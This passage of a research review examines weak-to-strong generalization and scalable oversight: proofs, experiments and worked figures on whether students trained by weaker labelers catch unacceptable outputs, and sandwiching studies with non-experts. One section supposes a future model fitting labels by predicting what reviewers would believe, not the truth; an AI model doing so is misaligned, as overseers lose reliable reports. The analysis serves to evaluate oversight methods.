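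The theorem on correcting labels rests on four assumptions, which apply to each true class separately:

- The labeler is wrong on fewer than half of the examples it labels.
- Correctly labeled examples have enough neighbors, such as paraphrases, among the wrongly labeled ones. The authors call this *expansion* and measure it with a number $c$.
- The student gives most examples the same answer as their neighbors.
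- The student fits the weak labels reasonably well.

For a student that always treats neighbors alike, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the labeler's error rate. If $\alpha$ is 20%, $c$ is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 15% of the weak labels, its error is at most 8%. With $c$ at 0.4, the bound is 23%, which is no evidence of a gain.

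A companion theorem covers examples that the labeler left unlabeled. These must have neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled examples, so that the correctly labeled ones can outweigh the wrongly labeled ones. The student must again fit the weak labels and treat most of the unlabeled examples like their neighbors.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on a pretrained representation and tested it on real reviews. The student's error rates below are the worst of five runs.

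| True class | Labeler's error | Measured expansion | Student's error, labeled reviews | Student's error, unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes on negative reviews, but on positive reviews it introduced at least as many mistakes as it corrected. It also did far better than guessing on reviews for which it had never seen a label. If positive reviews stood for unacceptable outputs, the student would be a better classifier overall than its labeler but would miss slightly more of the unacceptable outputs that the labeler had judged.

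Expansion fails where a whole region of outputs has wrong labels and few correctly labeled neighbors, which fairly describes a blind spot. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan show that one can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but the estimate requires knowing which labels are wrong. Finding the worst case exactly was also intractable, so they used a heuristic search.

### Gain measured by disagreement

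Another line of theory links the student's gain directly to its disagreement with the labeler. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict a number and measure errors by their mean square. They call the student's remaining error on the weak labels its *misfit*, and prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{labeler's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

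If the labeler's mean squared error is 0.20 and the trained student differs from the weak labels by 0.05, the student's error against the truth is at most 0.15.

In the proof, each prediction rule is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The rules the student can express form a region, and the labeler typically lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the labeler. If the region contains the truth and is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside), then the directions from the student to the labeler and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the labeler by moving a little toward the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from labeler to truth is then at least the squared distance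 from labeler to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality above.

A developer can compute this guaranteed gain from weak labels alone, but the guarantee holds only under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the loss is squared error and that the student's possible rules form a convex set, as they do when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. It also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the weak labels and that it can express the true rule. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student gets more data and can come closer to the truth. The first theorem's assumptions exclude the earlier student that copied every mistake and added new ones, but they allow a student that can express the labeler's rule exactly. In that case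 the misfit is zero, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss for labels. The student must again choose from a convex set of models that includes the truth. The theorem also requires an unusual training objective. The standard loss compares the student's probabilities with the labeler's using an asymmetric formula, and the theorem needs their roles swapped. The proposed student is a weighted mixture of many simple classifiers, which nearly satisfies the convexity assumption. In experiments with about 100 classifiers, the measured gain matched the misfit well, but the guarantee does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

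With fewer assumptions the guarantee becomes much weaker. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume only that the models give every class a probability above zero. They prove that the student's error lies between

$$\text{labeler's error} - C\sqrt{D} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{labeler's error} + C\sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is the disagreement between student and labeler and $C$ is a constant. So the student cannot improve much without disagreeing, while training tries to make the disagreement as small as possible. And disagreement allows a loss as readily as a gain.

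The same paper has a similar result for *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a two-class task, the student's average calibration error can differ from the labeler's by at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, which is about 10 percentage points if $D$ is 0.01. So a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated labeler will be badly calibrated too. This matters to a developer who wants to accept only outputs above some confidence threshold. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, the larger students tended to have larger calibration errors.

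### What the student brings from pretraining

In all these theories, the student has some advantage over its labeler. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the advantages in earlier work into greater capacity, heavier regularization (penalties that favor simple solutions) and early stopping. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains how early stopping can help in simple networks. The student learns the parts of the labeler's function that are no more complex than the true rule, and training ends before it learns much of the more complex parts, where the labeler's remaining errors lie.

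For language models, pretraining is probably the more important advantage. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a student that has to find one correct direction among very many. In its model, the data are bell-shaped (Gaussian) and vary most along one direction, which pretraining finds. Without pretraining, the student fails even with correct labels, because its random starting point gives it almost no signal. With pretraining, it succeeds if the dominant direction is close to the correct one, the labeler's systematic bias is small enough and the training steps are small.

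In their bound, the student's error falls at first and then levels off. Part of the remaining error comes from the size of the training steps. The rest is proportional to the square of the labeler's systematic bias, so neither more data nor a better starting point removes it. Random errors that average to zero do not add to this bias, which is the same contrast as between the two 80% labelers.

The paper also tracks real models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students and 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as labelers. The task was to predict which of two replies people had preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. In the earliest versions, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia, the student did not beat its labeler. Its accuracy then rose and eventually leveled off with some fluctuation. For Pythia on the harmlessness data,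 about 90% of the variation in the student's results was explained by how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from the pretrained model. The theory treats pretraining as a single simple step, but the experiments support its main prediction that the gain depends on what the student has already learned.

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, weak labels may mainly indicate which part of it to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. In its setup, pretraining gives the student the small group of directions relevant to a task, but not the correct combination of them. Training on the labeler's scores recovers that combination with far fewer examples than the student would need without pretraining, and preserves what the student has learned about other tasks.

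The theorem makes strong assumptions: every unit of the labeler must already point almost exactly in the correct direction, nearly all training inputs must come from the relevant group of directions, and the function to be learned must have a particular symmetry. Under the theorem, the student also aligns with the target no more accurately than the labeler does. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its labeler because it learns the target while keeping other abilities that the specialized labeler lacks. This is useful for building a capable model, but it gives no reason to expect the student to catch faults in the target task that the labeler misses.

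An experiment by Burns and colleagues fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. On a subset of their language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original strong model reached 72% accuracy. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, the same kind of classifier, again trained with correct labels, reached 78% and clearly beat the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82%. Weak training had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model than its outputs suggested, but the researchers needed correct labels to find them.

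### Errors that follow a misleading cue

A common kind of patterned error comes from a *spurious correlation*, in which a cue accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it. Photographs of cows often show pastures and photographs of camels often show deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background and misclassify a cow in a desert.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a labeler trained on data in which such exceptions are rare. Two proportions matter in their theory: the share of exceptions in the correctly labeled data used to train the labeler, and their share in the unlabeled data that the labeler then labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats its labeler once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the student may not beat its labeler even with unlimited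 weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

These results assume Gaussian features and linear regression without a penalty, in the limit where the amount of data and the number of features grow together. Both models can express the true rule, so the student's only advantage is making better use of its data, partly because its representation separates the object from the background more cleanly. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory. To remedy mismatched shares, Liu and colleagues also retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. This method consistently improved results across ten pairs of models and does not require anyone to mark the exceptions.

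The mismatched case could easily arise in certification. Reviewers may have learned to judge outputs from last year's model, whose long, polished answers were usually correct. If they then label outputs from a newer model that produces many long, polished and wrong answers, the shares no longer match. Adding many more such answers to the student's data would not necessarily help, since the reviewers would mislabel them in the same way.

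### Two reasons the experiments may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues warn that their students may have found it unusually hard to imitate their labelers, because pretraining had not taught them to predict the verdicts of small language models. A future model that has read a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human reviewer would say. In the test where PGR fell to 0.002, the labeler's verdict was written into the prompt. Nobody will do that for a future model, but if it can predict the reviewer's verdict from the output itself, it is in much the same position. It could fit human labels perfectly by reporting what the reviewer would think, and training on those labels alone would not favor reporting the truth instead.

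Larger students copied fewer mistakes when the labels came from small language models, whose errors larger models may have little reason to represent. The trend could reverse with human labelers, because predicting human text well involves predicting human misconceptions, and larger models are better at that.

Their other warning, which prompted the image experiment, is that the strong models may have already read similar questions with human answers during pretraining. The weak labels would then only have had to bring out what people had already written down. Consistent with this, the largest models did about as well on many tasks when given five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after full fine-tuning. Knowledge that humans lack would not appear in human text. A model might acquire it through trial and error, for example, and it may be harder to bring out.

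The image experiment, with AlexNet as the labeler, partly answers this. The DINO students recovered roughly half of the gap even though their pretraining included no category labels, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that was only implicit in a model. However, people recognize the categories easily, and the students learned only a linear classifier on top of a fixed representation. This left them little room to copy AlexNet's peculiar mistakes, so the experiment does not address the worry about imitation.

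### What a certifier must know about the labeler's errors

Since a labeler's accuracy does not determine the student's gain, a certifier needs to know how its errors relate to what the student can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for squared error and students with a linear learning rule. In the simplest case, the labeler's error splits into a part that the student can express, which it inherits in full, and a part that it cannot express, which it filters out. The student also has an error of its own, which would remain even with correct labels. So

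$$\text{gain} = \text{filtered part of the labeler's error} - \text{student's own remaining error}.$$

They give an example in which labelers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures would result if the labelers' error had parts of size 4 and 1, and the student added an error of 2 to whichever part it learned. Its error would then be 2 lower than the labelers' if it filtered out the larger part, and 1 higher if it filtered out only the smaller part.

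A certifier generally cannot tell from unlabeled data which case applies. Li and Cai show this with three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The labeler's score for each example is $2u + z + v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$. If the truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, the labeler's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is less accurate than the labeler. If the truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$, the labeler's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is more accurate. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both cases. In at least one of them, any procedure without correct labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time about whether the student is more accurate than the labeler.

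The truth in this example includes $v$, which the student cannot express. If the certifier knew that the student could express the truth, the gain would follow from the unlabeled data, as in the theorem by Charikar and colleagues. For a standard such as "this code has no security flaw", nobody can confirm from weak labels that the student can express the truth.

A limited set of correct labels can settle the question. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on how close the gain is to zero and how much the unlabeled data leave undetermined, not on the size of the student's representation. Correct labels can also help remove patterned errors before training. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network trained on a separate dataset uses the labeler's internal representation to predict which of the labeler's labels are correct. The student then learns only from the labels predicted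 to be most reliable.

For safety, the certifier needs these checks for each kind of unacceptable output, since an average can hide a kind that the labeler usually passes. At a minimum, the labeler must catch more than half of the outputs of each kind. If experts collect 30 random examples of one kind and the labeler flags at least 20, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement for that kind. If it flags only six, a student that fits the labels well will probably learn to pass that kind of output too, unless correct labels on similar outputs counteract this. Experts can run this check only for faults they already know about and can recognize.

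## Does the student catch unacceptable outputs that its labeler misses?

A weakly trained student usually makes fewer mistakes than its labeler, but a certificate depends on one kind of mistake, passing an unacceptable output. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 unacceptable and 1,000 acceptable outputs. The labeler judges 700 of each correctly and the ceiling model 950 of each, so their accuracies are 70% and 95%. Three very different students could all reach an accuracy of 82.5%, and therefore a PGR of 0.5:

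| Student | Unacceptable outputs flagged, of 1,000 | Acceptable outputs passed, of 1,000 | Sensitivity | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 950 | 70% | 0.5 |
| B | 825 | 825 | 82.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 950 | 700 | 95% | 0.5 |

Student A recovered half of the gap purely by raising fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity is the same as the labeler's. In this example, a student's accuracy must be above 85%, a PGR of 0.6, to prove on its own that the student's sensitivity is higher than its labeler's.

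A student's overall sensitivity also doesn't show whether it catches unacceptable outputs that its labeler misses. Student A might flag the same 700 unacceptable outputs as the labeler, or it might flag 490 of those and 210 of the 300 that the labeler passed. In the second case, a developer who blocks every output that either of them flags would let through only 90 unacceptable outputs instead of 300. Telling these cases apart requires the student's sensitivity on the unacceptable outputs that its labeler passed, which for student A could be 0%, 70% or another value.

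A student that flags everything would score 100% on this measure, so a study should also report how often the student flags *acceptable* outputs that the labeler passed. If a study reports only the overall sensitivity of the labeler and the student, those two figures still give a lower limit on the share of the labeler's misses that the student caught. Student B flags 125 more unacceptable outputs than the labeler, so it must have caught at least 125 of the labeler's 300 misses, or 42%.

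### How many of the labeler's mistakes does a student correct?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the closest published figure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study, using the confidence loss. They used the benchmarks' own answers as ground truth. On test examples that the labeler got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time.

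That correction rate leaves out the examples that both the labeler and the ceiling model got wrong, so it may make correction look more common than it is. The number of such examples can be roughly estimated from the paper's average accuracies. The labeler was right on 79.2% of examples, the student on 82.5% and the ceiling model on 86.3%, while at least one of the labeler and the ceiling model was right on 89.2%. So the labeler was wrong on 20.8% of examples, and the ceiling model was also wrong on more than half of those (10.8% of all examples). Some of these may be errors in the benchmarks, but many are probably mistakes that the two models share.

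The student corrected 71.9% of the remaining 10.0%, which is about 7.2% of all examples, or roughly a third of the labeler's mistakes. It may also have corrected some of the mistakes that the labeler shared with the ceiling model. The 7.2% alone would have raised accuracy from 79.2% to 86.4%. Since the student reached only 82.5%, the labeler must have been right and the student wrong on at least 3.9% of all examples.

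Goel and colleagues do not separate false alarms from misses. If the labeler's correctable mistakes were split evenly between the two, a rate of 71.9% could mean that the student corrected 72% of each, or that it corrected 95% of the false alarms and 49% of the misses.

The 2023 results have the same gap. In a two-class task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so its agreement with the labeler's mistakes shows how many it corrects. Burns and colleagues plotted this agreement for the language tasks, but they combined both kinds of mistake. Four of their 22 tasks come from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments about justice, duty, virtue and well-being, and would be the most relevant to a safety claim. The plots omit dataset names for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how the students did on these four. The researchers saved the labelers' verdicts on the test sets,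 so they could calculate the missing figure for every task without training another model.

A student can do clearly better than its labeler overall and still be no better on one class. In the film-review experiment by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, the student corrected most of its labeler's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the labeler on positive ones. This result may not be typical, because the labeler was a crude word-counting rule.

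### Experiments on safety tasks

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studies harmlessness training with conflicting goals. The hoped-for result is that a student applies what it learns from a labeler to similar dangers outside the labeler's knowledge, such as an unfamiliar drug.

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tested the most direct version of this, telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, with GPT-2 small as the labeler and GPT-2 medium as the student. The unsafe prompts came from two collections, AdvBench and S-Eval. These contained too few safe prompts, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful prompts", bringing the total to 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. The labeler's accuracy was 72.5%, the student's 75.0% and the ceiling's 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18.

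Combining the votes of several labelers, each trained on a different random sample, slightly improved both the labels (73.1%) and the student (75.4%). PGR still fell to 0.17, because the labels improved more than the student did.

Neither version includes sensitivity or specificity. If the test set had the same mix as the full dataset, 1,000 prompts would include about 560 unsafe and 440 safe ones, and the student would make 250 mistakes to the labeler's 275. That difference could mean the student caught 25 more unsafe prompts, raised 25 fewer false alarms, or raised 60 fewer false alarms but missed 35 more unsafe prompts. The paper gives one example of an unsafe prompt, a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos. Both the labeler and the student failed to recognize it as unsafe and produced irrelevant text, while the ceiling model refused. This is the kind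 of inherited miss that matters here, but one example can't show how common such misses are.

The ground truth is also a weak test of whether the student can recognize unacceptable outputs. A prompt counts as safe if it came from ChatGPT and as unsafe if it came from one of the two collections. The published safe examples are mostly polite essay questions about subjects like music festivals and the World Bank, so a classifier could learn to recognize their style without judging safety. The labels also apply to prompts rather than outputs, and a model can answer a dangerous request harmlessly or give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent one.

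The legal task in the same study comes closer to providing the numbers needed. It used questions about privacy policies from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and the models had to decide whether an excerpt was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues measured both ordinary accuracy and *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. When the classes are unequal and their proportions are known, these two figures determine sensitivity and specificity. But the results appear only in a chart, and an irrelevant excerpt doesn't violate anything. In the one example shown, the labeler called an excerpt relevant, while the student and ceiling model called it irrelevant.

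Other harmlessness experiments, including part of the reward-modeling work (where PGR was only about 10% in 2023), test whether the student can pick the better of two replies. A student can rank two replies correctly when both are unacceptable or both are acceptable, so its score on such pairs doesn't show which replies it would judge unacceptable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also examines the replies that trained models give. In a scenario about a lethal poison, only two models gave a reply that was safer than the preferred reply in the dataset. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from several weak labelers through RAVEN, the paper's own method. However, safety was judged by another model, GPT-4o, and the comparison covers only one scenario.

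### When the student itself can break the standard

So far the student has judged prompts or outputs. Weak labels can also train a student to produce outputs, and those outputs can themselves be violations.

For toxicity, Ye and colleagues had GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continue sentences from web text, and fine-tuned the student on the labeler's continuations. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.259 for the labeler, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. (The paper gives a PGR of 0.373, but its formula yields about 0.63.) Ye and colleagues count a continuation as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, but they report only the average, which can fall even if the share of toxic continuations stays the same or rises. The scorer also gives low scores to nonsense. Some of the student's continuations are barely readable,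 and one that trails off into talk of a "black knight" scored 0.455, just under the 0.5 threshold.

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined four properties that developers want in a trustworthy model. The labeler was usually a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and the student one with 410 million.

- Fairness: the models predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The measure was the difference between men and women in how often a model predicted a high income.
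- Robustness to changed style: the models judged sentiment in an existing dataset of film reviews rewritten in other styles, for instance with Shakespearean words.
- Adversarial robustness: the models handled six language tasks whose inputs someone had altered to cause mistakes.
- Privacy: given the start of an email from the Enron company's archive, how much of the rest would a model reproduce from memory?

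They trained each pair three ways: with no special measures, with an added penalty that taught the labeler the property, and with such a penalty for both the labeler and the student.

| Property | No penalty | Penalty for labeler only | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No gain | No gain | Student better |
| Robustness to changed style | Student better | Student better | Student better |
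| Adversarial robustness | Student better | No gain | Student better |
| Privacy | Student worse | Student worse | Student worse |

The gains were modest. On rewritten reviews, for example, students reached 75% accuracy, against 72% for a labeler trained with the penalty. With both penalties, fairness improved by up to 3 percentage points, a 60% reduction in unfairness. But a penalty on the student requires the developer to supply additional information, such as each person's sex or altered copies of the inputs. The student became fairer than its labeler only with this information, not from the weak labels alone. The gain in adversarial robustness also disappeared with a larger labeler of 70 million parameters.

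None of these measures can show whether a student catches violations that its labeler misses. Both robustness measures are just accuracy on harder inputs. The fairness measure does not use correct answers, so a model that predicted a high income for a random quarter of the men and a random quarter of the women would score perfectly.

The study measures violations directly only for privacy, where the student did much worse than the labeler. Without penalties, the labeler reproduced 18% of the email text and the student 45%. Penalizing only the labeler reduced its share to 14%, but the student's only fell to 44%. With penalties for both, the student still reproduced 26%. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorizing more of their training data, and note that even the ceiling model was no better on privacy than the labeler. A more capable student can therefore break a standard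 because of an ability that its labeler lacks. Better labels would not have prevented this, since the violation comes from the student's memorization rather than its judgment.

### Faults that are easy or hard for both models

A test on which the labeler misses almost nothing is little help in judging whether the student catches what the labeler misses. Openly toxic language is often recognizable from a few words, and a small model can learn those words almost as well as a large one. If both models catch nearly every violation, a high score for the student shows only that the task was easy. Faults that take expert knowledge to spot, such as a subtly wrong dose or a hidden flaw in code, would test the student better, but experts would have to supply the ground truth.

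A student can also do poorly in the same categories as its labeler. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small safety classifiers on the verdicts of larger ones, the reverse of the weak-to-strong setup. It reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, for seven categories of harm. The stronger models did reasonably well on physical harm and sexual content, scoring between 0.63 and 0.78. On harmful advice and illicit acts, both teachers and students scored between 0.29 and 0.42.

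The 8-billion-parameter teacher was hardly better than the 1-billion-parameter one on the weakest categories. The paper attributes this more to vague category definitions than to model capacity. If that is right, a stronger student would not help much on these categories either, because the labels themselves are inconsistent. An average over all seven categories would hide this, since a student could raise it by improving on physical harm while missing as much illicit advice as before.

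A safety classifier can be quite robust to wrong labels when the errors are scattered. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested this by corrupting some of the training labels for a 395-million-parameter classifier. The classifier lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of labels corrupted, and still scored 80.6 out of 100 with 30% of them wrong. A real labeler's errors are more systematic, so weak labels would probably hurt performance more.

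### Balanced tests and rare violations

Burns and colleagues balanced their test sets. They converted multiple-choice questions into single question-and-answer pairs, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and randomly dropped examples from any dataset where one class still made up more than 55%. In Ye and colleagues' dataset, 56% of the examples are unsafe. In real use, violations might be much rarer, such as one in a hundred outputs or one in a million.

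Balancing the set reduces the number of outputs experts must check. Researchers need roughly 100 of the labeler's misses to estimate the student's sensitivity on them to within about 10 percentage points. A labeler with 70% sensitivity misses about that many in 320 unacceptable outputs. A balanced set of 640 outputs contains 320 unacceptable ones, but at a base rate of 1%, experts would have to check about 32,000 random outputs to find as many. Sensitivity also does not depend on the base rate itself, so researchers can measure it on a balanced set and apply the estimate elsewhere.

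This works only if the unacceptable half resembles the violations that occur in use. Researchers usually fill that half with known violations or with prompts written to be unsafe. Such collections lack the faults that nobody recognized, which are the ones a weak labeler is most likely to pass.

Balance also distorts how scores translate into practice. Take 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unacceptable, and let the labeler and the students A and C from the first example filter them:

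| Filter | Unacceptable outputs released | Acceptable outputs blocked | Failure rate among released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 30 | 2,970 | 0.43% |
| Student A | 30 | 495 | 0.32% |
| Student C | 5 | 2,970 | 0.07% |

Student A releases the same 30 unacceptable outputs as the labeler, but its failure rate is a quarter lower because it also releases more acceptable ones. If a certificate gave only the rate, this would look like a safety improvement.

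Student A blocks so few acceptable outputs, however, that the developer could lower its threshold for flagging and perhaps catch many more unacceptable ones. A fair comparison therefore sets both models to the same rate of false alarms. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* recommends this for deployed classifiers, which have to keep false alarms rare. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen prompts, reasoning and final responses, at least reports missed violations and false alarms separately for each. The ranking measure in EleutherAI's weak-to-strong experiments needs no threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no developer would use. A lower threshold also doesn't help much with unacceptable outputs that a student scores as safer than most acceptable ones.

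The base rate of unacceptable outputs in the training data also affects what the student learns to flag. Suppose a labeler flags 70% of a certain kind of unacceptable output and 10% of acceptable outputs, and the student cannot distinguish that kind from some acceptable lookalikes. In balanced data, there might be 10 lookalikes for every 100 of the unacceptable outputs. The labeler flags 71 of these 110, so a student that follows the majority label learns to flag the whole group. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 times as many acceptable outputs for each unacceptable one, so the same 100 come with 990 lookalikes. The labeler then flags only 169 of the 1,090, and the student learns to pass the whole group, including the unacceptable outputs.

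One remedy is to give the rare class more weight. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) does this when it trains classifiers to find unsafe text among mostly harmless training data. The extra weight catches more unsafe text but can lower the overall F1 score, a tradeoff the researchers accepted. With weak labels, the extra weight would go to everything the labeler flags, including false alarms, but not to the violations it missed.

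### Does the student exceed its labeler?

This is well supported as a statement about accuracy on ordinary language tasks. Goel and colleagues found that students corrected about a third or more of their labelers' mistakes, and a defender can argue that there is no obvious reason for students to correct only false alarms when the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the same rates held for unacceptable outputs, a student in the first example would catch about 100 of the 300 that the labeler missed and miss about 35 of the 700 that the labeler caught. Sensitivity would rise from 70% to almost 77%. Rejecting every output that either the student or the labeler flags would reduce the misses further, to about 200.

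That reduction would be useful, but small for a certificate. If 1% of outputs were unacceptable, the two filters together would still let through about 20 of them in every 10,000 outputs, while a bound of 0.1% allows fewer than 10.

The rates may not carry over. On the task closest to safety, the student gained 2.5 percentage points, but nobody knows which class the gain came from. In the film-review experiment, the gain came entirely from one class. Models' errors may also be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even when the models come from different developers and after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that students gain less from labelers whose mistakes resemble their own. If the trend continues, a future labeler and its student will tend to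 miss the same outputs, at least when the labeler is a language model.

The skeptic has the better case on certification, because a certificate has to hold without favorable assumptions. Until someone has measured how many of the labeler's misses the student catches, for the kinds of fault in question, certifiers should assume that it catches none. A developer can still reasonably expect a student to make fewer mistakes than its labeler on familiar kinds of task.

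## What happens when non-experts or weaker models judge a stronger system?

A student trained on weak labels has to make up for its labeler's mistakes. Another approach is to help the labeler make fewer of them, for example by letting it question the strong model or hear two copies of the model argue. Researchers call this *scalable oversight*, meaning supervision that keeps working as models become more capable than their supervisors. This help is useful for certification if the labeler then flags unacceptable outputs it would otherwise have passed.

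### How sandwiching works

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way to test these methods before models surpass all human experts. Her example is health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but it tended to answer like a random internet user. The problem is how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had.

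*Sandwiching* places a model between non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The non-experts try to get the model to perform well, using any method that needs no expert help, and the experts then grade the results. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In another, people who speak only one of the two languages train a translation model with at most a dictionary to help them.

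The experts stay out until the end because the experiment simulates a future where nobody has their expertise. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed keeping them "completely and totally absent from the training process". Otherwise, a method might work only because of a little expert help. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that methods for learning from weak labels depended on having a few correct ones.

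One commenter objected that this problem is centuries old. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but the commenter argued that together they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Cotra agreed that outputs that only look good are a major problem, but hoped that attempts at sandwiching would lead to better methods.

### People with an unreliable assistant

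Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced expert graders.

One task used MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, not enough time to read the story, but the assistant had the full text. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes.

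Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person per task who scored higher alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model did, since these two hardly counted as non-experts. The table shows accuracy for the rest.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
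| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant clearly outperformed both people alone and the assistant alone. Some participants asked it for definitions and individual facts before asking for an answer. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, to check whether the answers contradicted each other. For QuALITY, participants asked for quotes they could look up in the story.

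The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is recognizing when a method is reliable enough to use. Seeing the answers seems to have helped little in practice, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

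On MMLU, the assistant raised participants' average self-rated confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and ended up close to accuracy. One likely reason is that participants could check the assistant's claims against the story on QuALITY, but had no outside source for the MMLU exam questions.

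The combined votes were much more overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct, so about 16 of the group's 22 errors came with maximum confidence. If a developer had sent only the less confident answers to an expert, the expert would have seen about 6 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, about 11 of the group's 14 errors came with maximum confidence. The formula for combining votes multiplies the four people's probabilities as if their judgments were independent, although all four had consulted the same assistant.

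### Correcting the assistant or deferring to it

Higher accuracy does not prove that the participants caught the assistant's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the MMLU conversations and suggests that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and otherwise taking the assistant's word. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. This evidence is indirect because harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations.

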